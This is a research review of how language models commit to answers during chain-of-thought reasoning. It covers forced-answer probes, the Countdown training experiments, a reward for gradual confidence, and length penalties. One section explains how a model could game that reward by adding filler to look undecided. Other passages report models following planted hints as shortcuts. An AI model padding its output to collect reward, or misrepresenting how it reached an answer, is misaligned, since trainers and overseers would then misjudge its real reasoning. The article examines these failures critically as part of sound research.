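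Some of this rise may come from the probe, since forced answers become more reliable as the reasoning goes on. But the content of the reasoning also matters. Ballon and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. Random tokens changed accuracy by at most about 4 points in either direction, and reasoning from a different question lowered it by as much as 18. The model's own tokens in random order raised accuracy by at most 11 points, while the original reasoning raised it by 18 to 33.

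A rising average is also compatible with sudden commitment on each question. If a third of the answers never change and the rest jump to their final value at different moments, the average still climbs smoothly. When the jump happens depends on the question. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that small Qwen2.5 models doing school arithmetic had the right answer after the first step on fewer than 5 per cent of the problems they eventually solved. By contrast, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that an answer forced before any reasoning matched the model's usual one on 67 per cent of forecasting questions, and that reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points.

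More reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, 7 to 11 per cent of answers on GPQA Diamond went from right to wrong. Wang and Zhu also found 29 problems on which Qwen3-8B reached the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. Confidence was little help in spotting these errors, because it rose by similar amounts for right and wrong answers.

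Ballon and colleagues also tested whether a model can recover from a wrong start. They took partial reasoning that had led one model to a wrong forced answer and gave it to another, usually stronger, model. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model could continue freely, it reached the right answer in 43 to 68 per cent of cases after receiving the first fifth of the reasoning, and in 26 to 50 per cent after receiving four-fifths. When it had to answer immediately, it did much worse, and after four-fifths of the reasoning it repeated the first model's mistake more than half the time.

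A bad start makes a model more likely to reach the wrong answer, especially when the bad start is long, but models often recover if they have room to continue. A stronger model might have solved some of these questions from scratch, so its success does not show that it found and corrected the error. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a model can recover from its own mistakes.

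### Early and right, early and wrong

If a model can answer an easy question immediately, the reasoning that follows wastes tokens but does not make the answer worse. This probably explains many of the early commitments described above. Qwen3-4B hardly ever changed its choice of tool. Wang and Zhu found that answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems could be recovered after 13 per cent of the reasoning, and answers to the hardest only after 63 per cent.

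Premature commitment needs separate evidence, from cases where the model was wrong. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, got wrong. They scored every option at the start, at each quarter of the reasoning and at the end. In 33.8 per cent of these errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint and kept it. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began but had fallen behind by the first quarter. In these cases, the reasoning itself seems to have caused the error.

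The picture still supported the correct option, since replacing it with a blank, blurred or unrelated image lowered that option's score more than the wrong one's. Pan and colleagues then left the written reasoning unchanged but made the model attend more to the relevant parts of the picture as it wrote its answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five tests. Committing to a wrong answer in the text had evidently not erased the evidence against it. But in two-thirds of the errors, the model settled on the wrong answer only after the midpoint, and Pan and colleagues don't report the same figure for correct answers, so we can't tell whether settling early made an error more likely.

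Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, propose that a model fails either by taking a wrong path early and staying on it (a committed failure) or by never settling (a persistently uncertain failure). To tell these apart, they measured how evenly the model spread its next-token probabilities and trained a simple classifier to predict from this whether the answer would be wrong. They called the pattern committed if the opening of the reasoning predicted failure better than the whole text did. Of 23 pairings of a model with a set of problems, 14 looked committed and 9 persistently uncertain.

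The distinction matters for majority voting. If a model keeps taking the same wrong path, most of its samples will give the same wrong answer and the vote will select it, whereas an uncertain model's samples will disagree, which shows the user that the answer may be unreliable.

The evidence for the two types is thin. The labels apply to whole sets of problems, so they do not identify which individual mistakes were committed ones. The opening's average advantage over the full text was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for most of the 14 committed pairings the uncertainty range included zero. Voting can miss a repeated mistake, but Thoria and colleagues tested it on three models, including one they had classed as committed, and even for that model, disagreement among 15 samples predicted failure much better than the uncertainty measure did.

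Neither study shows whether early commitment causes errors or merely accompanies them. The next section describes training experiments on an arithmetic game that link early confidence to flawed reasoning more directly.

### Walk or drive?

A popular example of premature commitment is the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but many models recommend walking.

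*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, July 2026) put the question to Qwen3-8B 210 times under five sets of instructions. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6. With no added instructions, 85 per cent of sampled replies were wrong. When the instructions required the STAR format, which has headings for situation, task, action and result, every reply recommended walking, whether or not the model reasoned first. Jo suggests that a format with an early "Action" slot commits the model to an answer.

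The effect is small, at three more wrong replies in every twenty, and the error was already very common. When Jo combined the format with a profile saying that the car was in the user's driveway, and let the model reason first, the error rate was back at 85 per cent. The format also puts the situation and the task before the action, which gives the model a chance to notice where the car is. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same format produced the right answer 100 times out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. Inside one longer prompt, the format worked in none of 20 trials, and inside another it worked in 6 of 20.

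The short distance explains more of the error than the format does. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven open models, six of which preferred walking to the car wash. Hiding the distance moved all seven towards driving. As the stated distance grew, the six switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible. In about 70 per cent of the failures in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the model treated the question as purely about distance. In another 10 per cent, it acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

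Jo also looked for the answer in Qwen3-8B's hidden states, using a second model trained to answer questions about them. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model returned "walk" for 15 of 22 replies (68 per cent), compared with 17 per cent of readings on unrelated text. It returned "walk" even for five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. Walking may therefore be Qwen3-8B's default answer, which reasoning occasionally overturns. Consistent with this, nine of the ten correct answers came when Qwen3-8B reasoned first. But the sample is tiny, and the second model's results depended heavily on how the question was asked. On 16 replies where the word "walk" was already in the text it was reading, it found the answer 11 times when asked to choose between walking and driving, but only twice when asked an open question about what Qwen3-8B would answer.

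A token limit nearly reversed one of Jo's findings. In the first run, which allowed 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to reduce the error, to as little as 45 per cent under one set of instructions. Jo then read the 35 replies that contained no recommendation and found that in 31 of them the model had run out of tokens while still reasoning. With 4,096 tokens the model finished every reply, and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

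## Training on the Countdown arithmetic game: how early confidence arises and how it can be reduced

Observing a trained model can show that early commitment and mistakes occur together, but experimenters can learn more by changing how the model learns and seeing whether the mistakes change too. Gai and colleagues did this mainly with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, given 467, 55 and 524 and a target of 936, the player can write (467 + 524) − 55. A program can check any answer instantly, and experimenters can make the game harder by adding a number or using larger ones.

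### Measuring when confidence rises

Forced-answer probes make the model answer several times at each of eleven checkpoints, from 0 to 100 per cent of the reasoning in steps of ten. The share of answers at each checkpoint that match the final answer gives a confidence trajectory for a single piece of reasoning. If the share climbs from 12 to 99 per cent, the reasoning probably contributed to the answer, a pattern Gai and colleagues call progressive confidence. If it exceeds 90 per cent from the start, the model had its answer before it wrote anything, which they call premature confidence. They use "premature" even when the answer is right, so their term is closer to early commitment than to premature commitment.

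To sort the cases, they computed Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the shares and the order of the checkpoints. This statistic uses ranks instead of the values themselves, so it equals 1 if the share rises at every checkpoint and is close to 0 if there is no trend. They classed reasoning with a ρ of at least 0.4 as progressive and the rest as premature.

ρ uses only ranks, so it does not reflect how high the confidence is or how suddenly it rises. A share that rises from 90 to 100 per cent, one point per checkpoint, has a ρ of 1. A share that is zero before the reasoning begins and 100 per cent at every later checkpoint has a ρ of 0.5, so it also counts as progressive, although the model settled on an answer within the first tenth of its reasoning. A second measure, which depends on the size of the rise, classified more than 87 per cent of cases the same way, but its cut-offs were chosen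 to match the first measure.

### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

Two models with 32 billion parameters answered questions from four benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini then split their reasoning into single statements, checked each statement against the question and the earlier statements, and listed the flaws.

| Benchmark | Flaws per answer, premature | Flaws per answer, progressive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
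| CSQA (everyday common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries and other long puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The link is strong on common-sense questions and weak on GPQA and MuSR. On MuSR, the order reversed at some other cut-offs for ρ.

Wrong answers usually come with flawed reasoning, which might explain the whole pattern, so Gai and colleagues repeated the comparison on correct answers only. On CSQA, with a cut-off of 0.5, 12.5 per cent of the premature answers contained a flaw, compared with 3.7 per cent of the progressive ones. At the usual cut-off of 0.4, the figures were 10.0 and 4.8 per cent. On GPQA, the gap was about 15 percentage points at 0.4 but less than 4 at 0.5.

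The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. On a CSQA question about what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, the model reasoned that murder causes people to go to jail rather than preventing it, then answered "go to jail". A model that had settled on its answer before reasoning might well contradict itself in this way.

Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. The question asks which ideas James might not like, given that James thinks of criminal justice as a computer program. At every checkpoint, at least 92 per cent of the forced answers matched the final one, so the model did settle early. It reasoned that James would probably favour a "control model" and answered "manual". Gai and colleagues call this a contradiction, but the answer seems consistent with the reasoning, because the question asks for an idea that James dislikes.

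The size of the link between premature confidence and flawed answers also depends on which model judges the answers. On CSQA, o3-mini found a flaw in 40.0 per cent of premature-confidence answers and 16.2 per cent of progressive ones, while DeepSeek-R1 found flaws in 30.0 and 20.4 per cent respectively. On MuSR, DeepSeek-R1 found a flaw in every answer.

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small models maths and coding questions that contained a shortcut, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number. They labelled the reasoning without using a judge, counting it as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. Confidence rose earlier in these cases. When one piece of shortcut reasoning was paired with one piece of genuine reasoning, their measure of early confidence identified the shortcut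 78 to 90 per cent of the time in maths and 64 to 77 per cent in coding. GPT-4o, which judged only the written reasoning, did worst overall.

This is independent evidence that early confidence can reveal a shortcut. But early confidence is expected here because the hint gives the model an answer at the start, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary questions.

### How ordinary reinforcement learning produces it

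Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with GRPO, DeepSeek's scoring rule, and rewarded only a correct final equation. At some points in training, the model stopped reasoning. Asked to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, it wrote one equation, which comes to 504, and then repeated a closing marker 44 times. When the prompt told a model that had stopped reasoning to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems, and a judge found 169 flaws. A model that had kept writing its reasoning throughout training solved 98, with two flaws.

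That comparison does not isolate early confidence, because only the second model wrote out its reasoning during training. The measurement had also changed, because on Countdown the experimenters compared forced answers with the correct answer instead of the model's own answer. A model that is wrong at every checkpoint therefore has a flat trajectory and counts as prematurely confident, even if it never favoured any answer. Looking only at correct answers avoids this problem. In a model that did write out its reasoning, 13.3 per cent of the correct but premature answers contained a flaw, compared with 6.2 per cent of the correct progressive ones, but the progressive group contained at most 17 answers.

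Gai and colleagues use two factors to explain why rewarding correct answers discourages reasoning on hard problems, where reasoning should help most. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate the model is when its confidence builds gradually than when it is high from the start. Reasoning accessibility is how likely the model is to produce gradual reasoning early in training. On a hard problem, the model rarely writes a valid chain of steps, so training has little good reasoning to reinforce and instead reinforces occasional lucky guesses. On the hardest problems, utility falls too, because the model fails with or without gradual reasoning.

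They tested this on four versions of the game. To estimate utility, they trained one model to be progressively confident and another to be prematurely confident, and compared their accuracy. To estimate accessibility, they measured the confidence pattern early in training. Two versions had similar utility, and the model ended up less prematurely confident on the more accessible one. The other two had similar accessibility, and the model ended up less prematurely confident on the one with higher utility. Two comparisons are weak evidence, especially since the measure makes a model look more prematurely confident on any version where it fails more often.

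Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about accessibility in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained tiny models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but a player whose key has failed twice should switch to a hammer. When players in the original training games made this switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer.

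Success could be predicted from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. About 35 such groups gave even odds. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch even at 1 in 232. If the same holds for written reasoning, low accessibility may reflect too little training rather than a permanent barrier.

A flaw in GRPO might also explain why the reasoning vanished. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the standard formula divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Each token in a correct 20-token reply therefore gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 200-token reply, which favours short correct answers. Gai and colleagues used this formula. However, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO because correct and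 incorrect attempts roughly balance.

Ordinary training can also lengthen reasoning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), a Qwen model of the same size began writing much longer replies about 30 steps into its training on Countdown, and its accuracy rose to about 60 per cent.

Some Countdown solutions are also hard because of the order in which a model has to write them. To write A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), it must commit to the first division before writing the complicated part in brackets. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 61 per cent of such expressions right, compared with 77 per cent when the complicated part came before the division. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80 and 83 per cent.

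Gai and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions before any reinforcement learning. Larger models did better, but a higher share of their answers were prematurely confident, even among correct answers. They may have known more of the answers, in which case some of their early confidence was justified.

### A reward for gradual confidence

The proposed remedy changes the score that GRPO gives each attempt. It uses six checkpoints, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. At each one, training records the share of forced answers that are correct, c, and multiplies it by a weight, w. The weights fall from positive to negative: 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. The sum of the products is the inner product of the two lists, and the new score is

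$$\tilde{A} = A - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k$$

Here A is the ordinary GRPO score and η sets the strength of the change. Three invented attempts show the effect:

| Attempt | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.77 |
| Confident from the start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Wrong throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

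With η at 1, the gradual attempt gains 0.77 and the early one only 0.08. The formula mostly works as a bonus for gradual confidence, although Gai and colleagues call it a penalty on premature confidence. An attempt loses points only if its forced answers tend to get worse as the reasoning continues. Unlike a length penalty, the formula does not count tokens.

The largest gain came on a hard version of Countdown, with four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 19.1 per cent after ordinary training and 61.1 per cent with the new reward. The share of answers with a flaw fell from 93.5 to 45.5 per cent overall, and from 23.5 to 9.2 per cent among correct answers. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2 to 81.4 per cent.

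Part of the 42-point gain came from a different effect. Unlike ordinary GRPO, the new reward can teach the model even when every attempt at a problem fails, because it gives some credit to an attempt whose forced answers were correct part-way through. When Gai and colleagues applied the reward only to attempts that ended correctly, the gain was 24 points.

The other gains were smaller. On science questions, the three Qwen3 models improved by 4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points, in order of size. Gai and colleagues say that larger models benefit more, but the middle one benefited least. On 500 hard maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 32.2 to 35.1 per cent. Gai and colleagues also measured coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. With 64 attempts per problem (Pass@64), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage of AIME 2025 rose from 36.7 to 43.3 per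 cent.

### How far to trust the gains

The 42-point gain depends on a weak baseline. After ordinary training, the model's coverage of the hard version was only 24.0 per cent with 128 attempts, barely above its accuracy with one, so it must have been repeating much the same attempt. The paper's appendix also gives that single-attempt accuracy as about 30 per cent, not 19.1. Park and colleagues trained a model of the same size with ordinary GRPO and reached 95 per cent coverage on four-number problems with 32 attempts. Their problems were different and they discarded unstable runs, so the comparison is loose. Still, the new reward may have fixed a training run that had gone wrong rather than improved one that was working. On the easy version, where ordinary training did work, the new reward added two points.

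The AIME result is even less certain. The test has 30 problems, so the 6.6-point gain means solving 13 problems instead of 11. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points with the random seed alone. Coverage over 64 attempts should vary less, but a difference of two problems is still very small.

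In *PACR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea more carefully, rewarding each step that makes the correct answer more probable. They used a version of GRPO without the length bias and averaged results over three training runs. Three models each gained 2.5 to 3.0 points on average across five maths tests, which is probably a better guide to what such rewards can do. However, most of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A variant that penalised steps with below-average probability gains learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy.

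These experiments show that changing the reward can improve accuracy and reduce flaws, but they don't establish that early confidence caused the flaws. On hard Countdown, the average weighted sum fell from −0.018 to −0.298, which Gai and colleagues interpret as a fall in premature confidence. But an attempt that is wrong throughout has a sum of zero, so almost any training that produced more correct answers would also have lowered the average. Comparing models of equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

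The new reward's effect on much larger models is also unknown, because all the models trained with it had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. If early confidence keeps rising with size, there may be more of it for the reward to correct, or the reward may discourage a model from using what it already knows.

### Could a model learn to look undecided?

A model can increase its bonus without reasoning better, by putting filler before its solution. Suppose it solves a problem in the first fifth of its text, so its forced answers are wrong at 0 per cent and right from 20 per cent onwards. The weighted sum is then −0.5. If filler delays the solution until just after the halfway point, the sum is −0.9 and the bonus nearly doubles.

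Gai and colleagues did not directly test whether the model had learned to pad its text. Filler alone would not explain why accuracy rose and the judge found fewer flaws. The trained model also acknowledged misleading hints somewhat more often in a safety test, and the reward trains only the reasoning before the forced answers, not the answers. Still, a model could learn both to reason better and to add filler.

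Asking the model how confident it is would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that models often reported lower confidence when they had taken a shortcut than when they had reasoned honestly, although no reward had encouraged this. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) argues that the probability of the answer also becomes a weaker indicator of the quality of the reasoning as the reasoning gets longer.

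In some artificial tasks, developers can calculate what the evidence supports and reward the model for acting on it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a simulator that tracks which answers are still possible. The reward penalizes the model heavily for answering while several remain possible and very lightly for taking one step too many. The model gains little by delaying an answer it could already justify, but the method needs a simulator that can calculate the correct belief at every step.

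## Token limits and rewards for brevity: what they do to accuracy

The simulator's reward penalizes a model for answering too soon. Commercial pressure usually favors quicker answers, so developers also train models to be brief. If time pressure limits reasoning, these models should lose accuracy.

### How a length penalty changes the reward

In the simplest version, which Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse, an attempt of L tokens earns

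$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here γ is a small charge per token. Suppose it is 0.0001, so that 1,000 tokens cost a tenth of the reward.

On an easy question, the model might be right in all four of its attempts, two of 1,000 tokens and two of 3,000. Without a penalty, every attempt earns 1, so GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, produces no training signal. With the penalty, the short attempts earn 0.9 and the long ones 0.7, so training favours the short ones. If the extra 2,000 tokens in the long attempts only rechecked the answer, cutting them doesn't reduce accuracy.

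On a hard multiple-choice question, the same charge can favour a guess (again with invented numbers):

| Approach | Tokens | Chance of being right | Average reward without penalty | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning | 8,000 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Quick guess | 200 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.245 |

With the penalty, guessing earns twice the reward of reasoning. Reasoning would earn more if γ were below about 0.00007, but on a question that needed 20,000 tokens, even a penalty that small would favor guessing.

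*Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) describes two early methods of rewarding brevity. Kimi k1.5's training compared several replies to the same question and penalised the longer ones. ThinkPrune cut off any attempt that passed a maximum length, which usually left it with no answer and so no reward. It then lowered the maximum in stages. Developers still use such penalties. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training involved several different length penalties, and that Kimi K3's penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget for the problem.

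### Easy problems, hard problems and the design of the penalty

Peng and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. These are the results for one of them, DeepScaleR:

| Test | Before training | Trained without penalty | Plain penalty | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.9% | 87.2% | 77.2% | 86.9% |
| MATH-500 | 90.1% | 89.5% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
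| AMC 2023 (competition) | 81.7% | 82.3% | 79.4% | 83.2% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition) | 31.1% | 30.8% | 27.5% | 29.8% |
| Average tokens | 4,522 | 4,182 | 2,981 | 3,095 |

They blame the plain penalty's losses partly on the group average. If n of G attempts are correct, with an average length of L̄, a correct attempt's score (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) is

$$A = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(L - \frac{n}{G}\bar{L}\right)$$

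Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and those 4 average 8,000 tokens. The formula counts wrong attempts as zero tokens when it averages over all 16, so it compares each correct attempt with a length of 2,000. If the penalty per token, γ, is 0.0001, a correct attempt of 12,000 tokens scores −0.25 and a wrong attempt scores −0.05, so training discourages the correct attempt more than the wrong one.

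Their other explanation is that a fixed penalty is too large for hard problems and too small for easy ones. The results only partly support this. AIME accuracy fell, but the largest loss was on school arithmetic, where the average reply shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. The training set contained no school arithmetic, so the model may have learned to be brief without losing reward for mistakes on such problems.

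The adjusted penalty compares lengths only among correct attempts and is weaker when few attempts are correct. It saved almost as many tokens as the plain penalty, and average accuracy was 72.2 per cent, compared with 68.3 per cent under the plain penalty. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the design of the plain penalty, not brevity itself.

A penalty can also distinguish between parts of the reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided each attempt into steps of about 350 tokens and measured how much each step raised the probability of the correct answer. Most steps added little, and only 4 per cent raised it by more than 0.5. Their method, SWAP, sets a target equal to the median length of the correct attempts. A longer attempt incurs a total penalty of

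$$P = \lambda \, \frac{L - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

With λ at 1, an attempt 50 per cent over the target incurs 0.5. SWAP places most of this on the steps that helped least. Li and colleagues compared it with simpler designs on another model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Design | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens on AIME 2024 | Average accuracy, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | 12,571 | 47.7% |
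| No penalty | 32.5% | 8,027 | 52.5% |
| Same charge for every step | 25.2% | 3,264 | 49.1% |
| Total penalty spread evenly over the steps | 32.9% | 6,568 | 53.4% |
| SWAP | 33.9% | 4,915 | 53.4% |

The model scored 7.3 points lower on AIME 2024 when trained with an equal penalty on every reasoning step than when trained with no penalty, and slightly lower than before training. The equal penalty also produced the shortest reasoning, so the drop may be due to how much reasoning was removed rather than which steps were. Accuracy did not drop on OlympiadBench, another hard set of competition problems, where the model scored 43.0 per cent with the equal penalty and 42.7 per cent with none.

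SWAP's model used less than half the tokens of the original and was more accurate, which shows that much of the original reasoning was unnecessary. But most of the accuracy gain came from the training itself, since the version without a penalty was only 1.4 points behind on AIME 2024. Strict budgets did worse in the same study. L1, which trains a model to keep to a length stated in the prompt, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's tokens by about 60 per cent and lowered its average accuracy from 64.2 to 59.0 per cent.

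Other designs are meant to remove the incentive to guess. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a penalty for exceeding a budget encourages the model to stop before it has solved a question, and adds a penalty for wrong answers that leave budget unused. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the model several problems and one token limit for all of them, so extra reasoning on one problem does no harm unless it leaves too little room for another.

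### Rewarding longer attempts after a failure

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, did the opposite and penalised wrong answers for being short. For each problem, they set a target length somewhat above what the model had used before training. A correct answer incurs no length penalty. A wrong one below the target receives

$$R_{\text{len}} = -\eta\,(L_{\text{target}} - L)$$

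If the model used 2,000 tokens before training and the target is 3,000, a wrong answer after 1,800 tokens loses 1,200η, while one after 3,000 loses nothing. A second penalty, on repeated phrases, discourages the model from padding its answers to reach the target.

Wang and colleagues report average gains of 4.4 per cent on reasoning tests similar to the training problems and 2.7 per cent on other tests. The two penalties worked together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. They are also compatible with the SWAP results, because SWAP shortened correct answers from a model that already reasoned at great length, whereas Wang and colleagues lengthened failed attempts and included a model that had not yet learned to reason at length in their tests.

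### Reasoning faster or stopping sooner

A model that uses fewer tokens may have reasoned faster, or it may have stopped earlier. Final scores don't show which. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) therefore compares pairs of runs on the same question after the same number of tokens, forcing an answer from any run that was still going.

Suppose a low-effort run finishes with the right answer at 400 tokens and a high-effort run needs 3,000. At 512 tokens, the low-effort run is ahead because it has finished. If instead neither run has finished by 512 tokens and the low-effort run gives better forced answers, its reasoning has made more progress in the same number of tokens.

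Researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which are trained to reason at low, medium or high effort, on GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro. They compared low and medium effort with high effort for each model on each test, which made eight comparisons. At the length where the lower-effort run stopped on its own, it was 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the high-effort run.

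At a fixed cut-off of 512 tokens, lower-effort runs led by 2.8 to 19.0 points, mostly because more of them had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to the lead. Pairs in which both runs were still reasoning contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and the difference between these unfinished runs was not clear in any of the eight comparisons. High-effort runs could be more accurate once they were allowed to finish.

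Qwen3-14B has no such settings, so Carlon and colleagues changed its prompt. When they stated a token limit and asked it to be concise, its typical reasoning became 12 to 17 per cent shorter, but accuracy at the same cut-off changed by only −0.9 to +2.0 points. The size of the limit hardly affected length. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median on GPQA Diamond from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

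Prompting the model to be concise and reach a usable answer early worked better. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent, and the share of runs that had finished with a right answer rose from 18.2 to 31.9 per cent. With this prompt, the unfinished runs also improved, by 2.7 points, so it seems to have made the early reasoning itself slightly more useful. By 2,048 tokens, the overall gain had shrunk to 1.0 point and was uncertain.

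A model that finishes reasoning early can also rule out the right answer. In 21 to 36 per cent of finished lower-effort runs, gpt-oss gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2 to 12 per cent of high-effort runs interrupted at the same length. Finished reasoning usually includes an answer, so part of this difference would probably appear at any effort level. Still, a user who interrupts a high-effort run is more likely to find the right answer among the remaining candidates than one who lets a lower-effort run finish.

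After a bad start, more tokens usually did not lead to the right answer. When Qwen3-14B continued at length from reasoning that had produced a wrong forced answer, it reached the right one in 27 to 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 per cent when it had to answer immediately. It returned to the same wrong answer in 36 to 56 per cent of cases.

### When longer reasoning adds nothing or does harm

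More time doesn't always improve a model's answers, so time pressure may not be the main limit on reasoning. Researchers use "overthinking" for reasoning that continues without improving the answer, and "inverse scaling" when accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning would lower accuracy. One prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when its reasoning was long. When the irrelevant material was Python code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent with longer reasoning, while that of OpenAI's o3 improved.

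The most striking result, DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70 to 30 per cent accuracy with five distractors, is harder to interpret because it comes from comparing the model's shortest and longest replies to the same questions. A model may write more once it has gone wrong, so the extra length could result from the error rather than cause it. The drop did not appear when Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined in both tests, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and all these models date from 2025 or earlier.

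Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models without internet access. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens at higher effort, with almost no change in accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points at higher effort. In 95 per cent of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at lower effort.

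Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model's own reasoning makes it more confident in an early guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that date, inventing details as it went. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 46 per cent of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17 per cent of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens, and the percentages do not show that the model settled on it sooner.

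Tight token limits lowered accuracy even on factual questions when they left the reasoning unfinished. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but they did not improve further at 2,048.

### Effort settings on current models

Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 at several effort levels. These are some of their results:

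| Test | Model | Low | High | Highest level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| AIME 2026 | Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | Kimi K3 | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |

Low effort lowered two of these models' mathematics scores by about 25 points, and the top setting added little. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at least one task at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest. That alone does not show that more effort did harm, because each task ran only once per level, and a check with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. Each task also has a time limit, which slower runs may be more likely to exceed.

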